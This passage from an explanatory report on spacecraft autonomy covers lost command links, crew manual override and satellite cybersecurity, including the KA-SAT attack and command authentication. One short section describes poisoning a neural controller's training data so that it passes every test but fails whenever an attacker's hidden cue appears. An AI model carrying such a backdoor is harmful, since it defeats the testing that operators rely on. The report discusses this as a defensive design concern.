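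Conventional automation ended the flight before the guidance software, the ambitious part of the mission, could be used for an approach. Starfish hasn't explained what triggered the shutdown or whether the craft had a command-loss timer. If it had one, the timer either couldn't turn the radio on or couldn't keep it on.

An earlier Starfish craft, Otter Pup, survived because people could still send it commands. In 2023 a malfunctioning carrier spacecraft released it, leaving it tumbling at almost one rotation per second. According to Payload, the team first confirmed that the craft could receive commands, then slowed the tumbling over the following weeks.

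### Four hours without a command

The best-documented recent case is Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA probe that launched on 26 February 2025 to map water on the Moon. Controllers lost contact the next day, and NASA ended the mission in July after months of listening for a signal. NPR, which obtained the investigation report through a freedom of information request, reported that the probe cost $72 million (*NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch*, 2026).

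Melito (2025), in *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report*, describes several errors that made one another worse. A wrong sign in the safe-mode commands turned the solar panels away from the Sun. A monitor for excessive voltage had its limit set too low, so it triggered a response four times although the voltage was never too high. A power specialist had found the right value before launch, but nobody had put it into the software.

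The team found the pointing error and corrected it, but did not save the correction in permanent memory. Whenever the false voltage alarms or other faults caused a reset, the panels went back to pointing the wrong way.

The resets also left the radio misconfigured. For four hours, controllers could detect the probe's carrier signal, but the radio could not receive the commands they had prepared to turn the panels towards the Sun and correct the limits. The radio came up correctly on its third restart, but the battery ran out within five minutes.

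The review board thought the probe could have recovered from any one of these faults, given enough time. A full test of the panels with the final software would probably have exposed the pointing error, but the builder, Lockheed Martin, never ran one. The probe also had two parallel authorities for entering safe mode, where one would have been safer. The response to the voltage alarm should have stopped the safe-mode commands but didn't, and the conflicting commands caused a reboot.

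Otter 24C and Lunar Trailblazer both suggest that an automatic response should turn off the command receiver only for a limited time, and that a separate device the response cannot disable should turn it back on. A simple hardware timer would be enough. Many spacecraft go further and have no way to switch off the receiver, only the transmitter.

Keeping a receiver on all the time uses power that a craft in trouble may not have. If it draws 5 W (an invented figure), it needs 120 Wh a day. Listening for ten minutes in every hour cuts that to 20 Wh, but makes a rescue slower. If controllers don't know the receiver's schedule, it will be on during at least part of a low-orbit satellite's ten-minute pass over a ground station only about one time in three.

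Testers should trigger each response in every state the craft might be in and check that the craft still accepts commands afterward. They should also trigger responses repeatedly. Lunar Trailblazer reached its reboot limit, which the board lists among the root causes, so designers need to decide what a craft does after its last permitted attempt. Listening for commands is a sensible choice, except for a craft like AstroForge's Autonomy-1, which is meant to fly without them.

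### Reconnecting after a silence

Restoring the link creates a new risk. Eurasia Review points out that the first command in the queue may no longer be right by the time it arrives.

Suppose a rover has a queued command to drive 20 m straight ahead. While out of contact, it turns 30 degrees to avoid a rock, as its mandate allows. If it then carries out the old command, it ends up 10 m from the intended line, outside a corridor that extends 5 m to either side.

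The Bundle Protocol, an internet standard for networks with long delays, stores messages until a link is available and deletes them when they expire, but it cannot check whether a command still makes sense. One way for the spacecraft to check is to number every important change in its state. Each command carries the number its writers assumed, and the spacecraft holds back any command whose number is out of date.

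Controllers then have to reconcile their records with the craft's. Eurasia Review suggests establishing which commands the craft carried out or rejected, which permissions have expired, and how the craft is now configured. Controllers can then cancel or rewrite the remaining commands. For a craft at Mars, this process takes at least as long as a signal's round trip.

Lunar Trailblazer's engineers had left the command counter out of its telemetry, and the team did not fully understand how the craft authenticated encrypted commands in safe mode, so they were unsure which commands it had received. Repeating a command is risky in that situation. If a craft has already carried out "turn the panels by 180 degrees", sending the command again undoes the correction. "Point the panels at the Sun" is safer because sending it twice does no harm.

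Reconciling records must not keep operators from rescuing a spacecraft. When Lunar Trailblazer's radio finally worked, there was no time to compare records. Designers should therefore choose a few commands that are safe in any state, such as pointing the solar panels at the Sun or stopping a faulty response, and let the craft obey them before comparing records. The craft should act only once it has verified who sent them, because an attacker could use these commands too.

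### What NASA requires for crews

Astronauts can take over without a radio if the spacecraft is designed to allow it. NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023) sets out the technical requirements. NASA took them unchanged from an older directive, NPR 8705.2C, and postponed many suggested changes to a later revision. Missions beyond low Earth orbit must also follow Revision B of NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024).

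The standard requires manual control of flight path and attitude, with an exception during ascent. The crew must be able to bypass the automation and fly any path, or take any attitude, that the control system can produce, so a button that only aborts a docking doesn't count as manual control. The standard also uses "autonomous" to mean independent of Earth, so a capsule that an astronaut steers by hand behind the Moon is autonomous in NASA's sense.

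Manual control is a poor backup if steering the spacecraft takes great effort. NASA therefore requires a score of 3 or better on the Cooper–Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate a vehicle's handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). At that level, pilots hardly need to compensate for the spacecraft's flaws. A crew must also be able to control an uncrewed craft flying near them if this could prevent a catastrophe.

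A NASA presentation on the history of these rules explains that the agency still prescribes some features because nobody can validate reliability calculations. Engineers could otherwise argue that their automation is reliable enough to need no manual backup. The presentation lists manual control among the few requirements that always cause the most dispute.

### From a locked panel to a touchscreen

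When Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961, the manual controls of his Vostok capsule were locked because doctors feared that weightlessness might affect his mind. To steer, he would have had to enter a three-digit code, which he carried in a sealed envelope. If he could open the envelope and enter the code, he would be considered fit to fly. Colleagues told him the code before launch anyway, and he never needed it.

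SpaceX's Crew Dragon also flies itself, but its crew can intervene directly. On its first crewed flight, in May 2020, Doug Hurley tested the manual controls on a touchscreen, including during a hold about 220 m from the space station. He then let the software dock the spacecraft. Testing at that distance gave him practice with the real controls while leaving plenty of room to correct a mistake.

For Artemis II in April 2026, NASA set aside about 70 minutes of the first day for the crew to fly Orion by hand near its used upper stage. The trial was meant to show how precisely pilots could control the capsule, because later Orion crews will have to dock with other spacecraft. But a planned trial with an alert crew cannot show how well they would take over if something surprised them late in a long flight.

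### Two rescues and a collision

On 16 March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott had just docked Gemini 8 with an uncrewed target when the joined craft began to roll. They suspected the target and undocked, but the rolling got worse. One of Gemini's own thrusters was stuck open, and without the target attached, it had much less mass to turn. The capsule reached about one revolution per second, fast enough to threaten the astronauts' vision and consciousness.

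Armstrong turned off the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry. This used about three quarters of the re-entry fuel, so mission rules required an early landing. The crew were out of contact with the ground for much of the emergency. Their first diagnosis was wrong, but they had a second, independent way to steer and enough time to try it.

Boeing's Starliner needed help from both its pilot and ground controllers to dock with the space station on 6 June 2024. During the approach, five of its 28 small thrusters stopped working. Butch Wilmore took manual control and held the capsule roughly in position, although he later said that for a while it could not move in every direction. Controllers in Houston then asked him to take his hands off the controls and restarted the thrusters from the ground. Enough recovered for the software to complete the docking.

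In February 2026, NASA published its investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural problems. Manual control had given ground controllers time to work, but it could not replace failed thrusters.

The Mir collision of 25 June 1997 happened during a test of manual control. Russia wanted to know whether crews could dock its Progress supply ships by remote control, which would save the cost of automatic equipment made in Ukraine. Vasily Tsibliyev steered the ship from inside Mir, using a television picture from the ship's camera. Controllers had turned off the radar that measured distance because they suspected it had interfered with the picture during a failed test in March. Tsibliyev had also been in orbit for more than four months, without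 access to a training simulator.

Speed is very hard to judge from such a picture. If the ship approaches at speed v from a distance D, the station's image grows by a fraction v/D each second. At 3 m/s, that is only 0.3 per cent per second from 1 km away, and 3 per cent from 100 m. If the ship braked at 0.05 m/s², it would need 90 m to stop, so by the time the image was obviously growing, it would be almost too late to brake.

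The ship hit Mir's Spektr module and punctured it. The crew cut the cables that ran through the hatch and sealed the module off, and the station lost much of its power. Russian officials at first blamed Tsibliyev. But planners had assigned him this difficult task and removed the instrument that would have made it easier. In 1994, Mir's crew had used the same remote control to save a docking after the automatic system failed, so manual control was useful as a backup when the conditions were right.

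### How long a takeover takes

Most experiments on takeover involve cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take control.

A person can take control before they understand the situation. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People placed the other cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking back control.

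The difference between these response times matters in a docking. In the earlier example, a craft approached at 0.1 m/s and needed half a metre to brake. An astronaut who only has to press an abort button, and does so in 2.7 seconds, can prevent contact if the problem appears at least 0.8 m away. An astronaut who takes 40 seconds to regain steady control needs 4.5 m. Astronauts are better trained than average drivers but may have been watching for much longer, so their actual times could be shorter or longer. Still, the figures suggest that designers should offer a simple abort as well as full manual control.

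In a simulated lunar lander, Hainley and colleagues (2013) found that pilots' workload rose and their awareness fell as they took over more of the steering from the autopilot. The simulation is closer to the real task than driving is, but it cannot reproduce the danger.

Practice helps, but it has to include surprises. In the driving studies, people took over faster if they had already done so once during the experiment. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies in a flight simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency appeared as it did in their regular training, but less quickly and consistently when it came unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation had mostly kept their ability to handle the aircraft, but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments. An astronaut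 who practises only with the hand controller may therefore be neglecting the skills that are more likely to fade.

Displays can also speed up a takeover. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when a warning used sound or vibration than when it was only visual. A warning should also make clear to the astronaut what has changed. A docking display could show distance, closing speed and remaining stopping distance, the information Tsibliyev lacked.

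How well people can take back control also depends on how much the automation was doing beforehand. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) analysed 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was greatest when the automation chose the action instead of only analysing information. This supports automating the parts of a decision separately, at least where a person has time to make the choice.

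### When an override makes a flight safer

Let f be the probability that the automation fails dangerously during a flight, s the probability that the crew then takes over successfully, and m the probability that they interfere with working automation and cause an accident. An override reduces the risk if

fs > (1 − f)m.

If the automation fails once in 1,000 flights and the crew can rescue half of those flights, the override helps as long as harmful interference happens less than about once in 2,000 flights. If lack of practice reduces the crew's success rate to 5 per cent, interference has to be ten times as rare. The override becomes harder to justify as the automation improves, because fewer flights need rescuing and the crew gets less practice.

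Designers can change all three numbers. Gagarin's code made accidental interference less likely, but would have slowed a rescue. An abort button is quick to use and needs little skill, but is dangerous when aborting is worse than continuing. A separate set of thrusters, like the one on Gemini 8, makes success more likely because the crew isn't relying on the equipment that has just failed.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An override puts people in this position if they lack the time to use it, or the information or practice to use it well. The company whose abort option increased trust without improving safety may have put its operators in this position, even if it meant to reassure them.

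Designers can find out before launch whether people can take back control by running trials in which the automation fails without warning, and others in which it works correctly but appears to be failing. They should count the accidents people cause as well as the ones they prevent. After a real accident, investigators should compare the time the person needed with the time available. If a pilot needed 35 seconds and had five, the designers had already left the decision to the machine, even if the manual put the pilot in command.

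## Protecting satellites and their decisions from attack

The command link that lets controllers rescue a failing spacecraft could also let an intruder take control of it. Publicly known attacks on satellite systems have mostly hit ground equipment, but a spacecraft that makes its own decisions gives attackers more targets.

### What an attacker can reach

| Part of the system | Why it is vulnerable | What an attacker could gain |
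|---|---|---|
| Ground stations and control centres | They connect to office networks and the internet | The ability to send valid commands or stop the service |
| User terminals | Anyone can buy one and take it apart | A way to cut off users or study the network |
| Radio links | Anyone within range can listen or transmit | Private data, or a blocked or falsified signal |
| Spacecraft software | Nobody can visit the craft to repair it | False readings or control of the craft |
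| Suppliers | Many companies in many countries provide parts and code | A hidden change that is already on board at launch |

Much of the equipment on the ground is ordinary information technology. Journal du Net's *Cybersécurité : les inquiétantes vulnérabilités du secteur spatial français* (2026) reports a survey of 170 French space companies in which web servers accounted for 81.8 per cent of the potentially critical weaknesses. Antoine Hautin, vice-president of one of the organisations behind the survey, thinks a remote takeover of a satellite is unlikely today, and that intruders could more realistically compromise the ground systems that send commands.

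Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground* points out that a compromised server can be replaced, but a satellite keeps the hardware it launched with, often for a decade or more. Weaknesses introduced by suppliers are therefore especially hard to remove. NASA develops its Core Flight System, a widely used software framework, under strict checks, but *SpyChain* (2025) warns that the sensors and radios satellite builders add to it do not always go through the same checks.

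### How attackers cut off KA-SAT users

On 24 February 2022, hours before Russian tanks entered Ukraine, attackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers used a badly configured remote-access device to reach the network that managed customers' modems. They then sent ordinary management commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory, and large numbers of modems went offline within about 45 minutes.

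The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat also shipped nearly 30,000 replacements in the first five weeks. About 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe lost remote monitoring and control, though they kept running. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had interfered with the satellite itself.

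CFR's *Targeting of Viasat’s satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence and reports that Ukraine lost military communications. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly. Both accounts could be true if Ukrainian forces also used the consumer service.

The commands were valid and came from a trusted network, so the modems carried them out. Checking where the commands came from would not have stopped this attack, but a limit on how many modems anyone could change per hour would have contained it. If the limit had been 100 (an invented figure), the attackers could have disabled about 75 modems in 45 minutes. A similar limit could protect a satellite constellation from a malicious update, but it would also slow urgent repairs.

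### Other attacks

Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector by searching Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*, reports that none of them affected a satellite in orbit. Because this kind of search finds only attacks that somebody made public, it can miss incidents that governments classify or that operators record as technical faults.

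Wars account for some of the cyber operations against the space sector. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reports at least 25 such operations between 28 February and 30 April 2026, and more than 67 during the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025. It can take years to learn who was responsible for an attack. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance did not admit its 2023 attack on the Russian satellite operator Dozor-Teleport until August 2025, according to Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025* (2026).

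Other attackers steal data. In December 2025 a hacker claimed to have taken over 200 gigabytes from ESA, including source code and access credentials. ESA confirmed only that the incident may have affected a very small number of external servers used for unclassified engineering work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Space Agency Confirms Server Breach*. ARY News' *Hackers claim massive data theft from ESA, targeting Airbus and SpaceX documents* (2026) reported that another group then claimed to have taken 500 gigabytes more, and that ESA began a criminal investigation. Stolen designs could help an attacker find a weakness in a spacecraft later, though they don't give anyone control of it.

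### What researchers have demonstrated

In August 2023, the US Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) invited hackers to attack a real satellite. AFRL's *Hack-A-Sat’s Moonlighter satellite deploys to low earth orbit* explains that Moonlighter, a three-unit CubeSat, had no propulsion, so the contestants could not move it out of its orbit. Five teams took on seven challenges in orbit and two on the ground. Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force’s first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023) reports that they had to make Moonlighter photograph a place of their choice and bypass its restrictions on photographing certain places.

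The organisers had built Moonlighter to be hacked, so the contest doesn't show how easy it would be to attack an ordinary satellite. But those blocks resemble the limits in a mandate, which no longer protect anyone if an intruder can change the software that enforces them.

In *Don’t Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) only listened to satellites, using equipment that cost about $600. They pointed a rooftop dish in San Diego at 39 satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. They recorded signals from 411 transponders, the relays that amplify a signal and send it back to Earth, and found unencrypted internet traffic on half of the links. The traffic included telephone calls, text messages, tracking data for military systems and messages from utilities.

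The data intercepted in *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* (2025) was customers' traffic, so the study does not show that anyone could have steered the satellites carrying it. From one site, the team could hear only one direction of each connection. The paper confirms that T-Mobile, Walmart and the telecoms company KPU have since fixed the problem. Much of the equipment already supported encryption, but using it takes bandwidth and power, may require an extra licence, and makes faults harder to find.

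Researchers have also found flaws in software that controls satellites. Olchawa and Starcik's *Burning Trashing Spacecraft Crashing* (2025) lists several critical ones in the mission-control program OpenC3 Cosmos. In a simulation, their company, VisionSpace, sent a satellite an unauthorised command to fire its thrusters, according to N2K. Mediasat's *Исследователи заявили о полном взломе терминала Starlink Standard Actuated* (September 2026) reported that the security team Darknavy had gained full control of a Starlink terminal it had bought. It also mentions a critical flaw, found in August, in a NASA web interface for satellite commands.

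In November 2026 the conference organiser CYSAT reported that a flaw in one widely used radio module could let attackers take over the command links of at least 28 active missions. This is the most worrying finding for spacecraft already in orbit. CYSAT also reported a study that found 2,827 flaws in open-source flight software. That total alone is a poor measure of the danger, because it does not separate flaws an outsider can reach from those that need access to the spacecraft.

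### How AI helps attackers

Poirier told Space.com in *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse* that she knew of no AI-enabled attack on a space system, but that AI had greatly reduced the time attackers need to exploit known weaknesses. Olchawa said language models can now explain communication formats that once took extensive study. Researchers at the Estonian cybersecurity centre CR14 thought AI might be able to cause havoc in orbit within two years.

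In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI systems were improving at cyber tasks faster than earlier trends had suggested. Tests of these skills usually involve ordinary computer networks, so they are better evidence of the risk to ground stations than to spacecraft with unusual software. The results still matter for satellites because attackers have mostly got in through ground systems.

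Suppose a flaw in a satellite fleet's software becomes public. Attackers need 30 days to exploit it, and the operator needs 60 days to test a fix and send it to the satellites, so the satellites are exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure grows to 58 days. The operator can't safely shorten its tests by as much, because a bad update could disable the fleet. It therefore needs temporary protection, such as switching off the affected function.

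### What autonomy changes

Autonomy makes losing the radio link less damaging. If a satellite needs approval for every manoeuvre, an attacker can stop it from manoeuvring by jamming its radio. A satellite authorised to act alone for two days can carry on for that long before it has to wait or return to a safe orbit.

An autonomous satellite's decisions depend on its measurements. Many satellites find their position from GPS or similar signals. Jamming drowns these signals out, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Computer Weekly's *As space gets crowded, cyber threats from jamming to stalker satellites loom* describes cases of aircraft receiving wrong positions. Satellites are farther than aircraft from most transmitters on the ground, but they rely on the same kind of signal.

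The European navigation system Galileo now adds a digital signature to its messages so that users can detect forgeries, according to WAM's *EU ramps up space security measures amid rising satellite threats, orbital congestion* (2026). Although the signature authenticates the content, it does not by itself show that the signal came straight from the satellite. A delay along the way would shift the calculated position.

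Attackers can also target camera inputs. Laboratory experiments have shown that specially designed patterns can make an image-recognition network misclassify images with high confidence, and software that estimates another satellite's position and orientation could have the same weakness.

Someone could also tamper with a network's training data so that the network behaves normally except when a particular cue appears. Ordinary testing is poor at detecting this. The 808 flawless trials discussed earlier put an upper bound on a controller's failure rate only in conditions like those tested. If none of the trials includes the cue, the controller can pass them all and still fail every time an attacker uses it.

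### Obeying every rule on false information

Suppose a mandate forbids a spacecraft from coming within 200 m of another satellite, and a false signal makes the distance appear 150 m greater than it is. When the measured distance reaches 200 m, the controller stops the spacecraft, which is really 50 m from the satellite. Every check still indicates that the controller has kept to the rule.

If an attacker falsifies a spacecraft's distance readings, runtime assurance that uses the same readings would fail, as DART's collision-avoidance function did. A tamper-proof log would record decisions that were correct for the false distance. The attacker can also keep the false readings consistent, so the spacecraft needs a measurement that the attacker cannot influence by the same means.

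### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | What it helps prevent | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Commands from strangers, and old commands sent again | Lost keys can lock out the craft's own controllers |
| Encryption | Eavesdropping | Bandwidth, power and harder troubleshooting |
| Signed updates | Changes to software after its maker has signed it | A signature doesn't show that the software is harmless |
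| Cross-checked sensors | Decisions based on one false input | Mass, power and false alarms |
| Separated functions | A compromised camera gaining control of the thrusters | Extra hardware and less flexibility |
| Protected recovery mode | Losing the craft after a bad update | Its old software may keep flaws that nobody can repair |

To authenticate a command, controllers use a secret key to calculate a short code from the command and a counter. The craft repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It accepts the command only if the codes match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted, so an attacker cannot reuse a recorded command. A random guess at a 128-bit code has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. Sending the code takes 0.13 seconds at 1,000 bits per second but 12.8 seconds at 10 bits per second, a delay that might matter when a distant craft is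 in trouble.

Managing the keys is the harder problem. Each satellite in a fleet needs its own key. Patrick Trinkler, whose company CYSEC sells key-management systems, told Computer Weekly that with a shared key, "If you lose one key, you lose all satellites."

Signed updates work in a similar way, except that the maker signs with a private key and the craft needs only the public key to check the signature. CYSAT reports that a reaction wheel from the company CubeSpace would run firmware without a valid signature if an attacker had physical access to it, so the main danger is before launch. For a new neural network, a signature confirms only that the craft received the file its developers approved. The developers still have to know where the training data came from and retest the network.

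A recovery mode should be stored in memory that ordinary commands cannot overwrite. Like safe mode, it needs to keep the satellite powered and in contact with controllers, but it should also let them replace compromised software, and it must not depend on that software.

### A craft that narrows its own authority

A servicing satellite is waiting behind a client satellite at an altitude of 400 km. Its mandate lets it approach to 200 m on its own. The client shares its GPS position, which puts the distance between them at 500 m, with a standard deviation of 4 m. The servicing craft's laser rangefinder gives 440 m, with a standard deviation of 3 m. (The distances and limits are invented.)

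If the errors are independent, the difference between the two readings should have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 m. A difference of 60 m is 12 times as large, so ordinary noise cannot explain it. The craft doesn't know whether someone has falsified a signal or the rangefinder is broken. Its designers have given it these rules:

| Situation | What the craft may do |
|---|---|
| The distances agree to within 15 m | Approach to 200 m |
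| They disagree for more than ten seconds | Stop approaching; make only burns that are safe at both distances |
| They still disagree after ten minutes | Back away along a path that is safe from both distances |
| They agree again | Keep the narrower limits until controllers have found the cause |

After ten minutes, the craft increases its forward speed by 1 cm/s and then coasts. It first moves about 4 m closer to the client but is about 166 m further behind one orbit later, as calculated earlier for a speed error of 1 cm/s. The distance is then 606 m if the rangefinder was right and 666 m if GPS was right, so the craft has backed away safely without having to determine which sensor was right.

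The last rule keeps the craft from regaining full authority as soon as a false signal stops. Controllers can compare both readings with independent tracking from the ground before they let the approach continue.

An attacker could still exploit these rules to interrupt the mission, because any lasting disagreement makes the craft retreat. Losing a day of inspection is better than a collision, but repeated retreats would use up fuel, so the mandate should limit how many the craft may make. A satellite with debris approaching should instead keep its permission to dodge, but only with manoeuvres that are safe for both estimates of its position.

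### An override that an intruder could use

An override is an attractive target because it is designed to bypass the machine's decisions. Stricter access controls hinder intruders, but they can also keep out the people who need to rescue the craft.

Suppose each key has a 2 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency and a 1 per cent chance of falling into an intruder's hands during the mission. If these events are independent, the number of keys has the following effect:

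| Keys required | Controllers locked out | Intruder gets in |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 2% | 1% |
| Both of two keys | 4% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Requiring any two of three keys protects against both theft and loss better than relying on one. Keeping all three on the same network removes the protection against theft, because one intrusion like the one at KA-SAT could expose them all. Reaching a second key holder also takes time, which Lunar Trailblazer's controllers did not have.

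Designers can require only one key for the few commands that are safe in any state. Loading new software, expanding the spacecraft's decision-making authority or disabling a safety limit should require two. During a capture, "abort" should require one key before the point of no return and two after it.

The earlier condition for a useful override also needs another term:

fs > (1 − f)m + k,

where k is the probability that an intruder uses the override to destroy the craft. As before, f stands for a dangerous failure of the automation, s for a successful rescue and m for harmful interference. If f is 5 per cent and s is one half, the override saves 2.5 per cent of missions, so it is worth having even if k is 1 per cent, provided people rarely interfere by mistake. If f falls to 0.1 per cent, the override saves only 0.05 per cent, and the same k makes it much more dangerous than having none.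 Better automation therefore calls for tighter control of the override.

AstroForge's plan to fly a mission without commands would prevent attacks through the craft's radio link, provided the craft ignored every transmission it received. False sensor readings or a compromised part could still cause it to make wrong decisions.

### What US and EU rules require

The United States has no comprehensive cybersecurity law for commercial satellites. Space Policy Directive 5, issued in 2020, recommends protecting commands and ground systems but doesn't bind private operators. NASA requires its own missions to encrypt commands, with some exceptions. CYSAT reports that the Satellite Cybersecurity Act has cleared committee for a third time. Earlier versions would have required the government to publish voluntary recommendations.

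Other recent measures are also voluntary. In March 2026 the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on securing satellite communications in low Earth orbit. The same month, the engineering association IEEE approved a design standard for secure satellites, but the companion standard on security controls was still unpublished in November.

In the EU, the NIS2 directive already sets binding cybersecurity duties for many operators of ground infrastructure. It doesn't cover every part of a space system, which was one reason why the European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *Beyond NIS 2*, the Commission's text would require operators to:

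- hire testers to imitate realistic attacks before launch and at least every three years afterwards
- authenticate communication all the way between control centres and spacecraft
- encrypt commands according to the risk
- manage risks from suppliers and list critical parts from outside the EU

The Council, which represents the member states, kept these duties in its compromise text. The European Parliament's industry committee wants to delete the separate provisions and rely on NIS2 instead. It approved its report on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). The Act is still a proposal, and CYSAT described it earlier that month as stuck in the Council.

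UNN's *US opposed the EU's new space law* (2026) reported that US officials met European diplomats in Brussels on the day of the vote to oppose the Act, partly because it would apply to foreign satellites. Parliament's approach would spare companies a second set of rules, but it would leave a gap unless lawmakers also extend NIS2 to the spacecraft themselves. The Commission's text goes further in protecting commands, but an authenticated command link doesn't protect a satellite from a false GPS signal. Regulators who approve a mandate could address that risk by asking what the craft will do when its sensors disagree.
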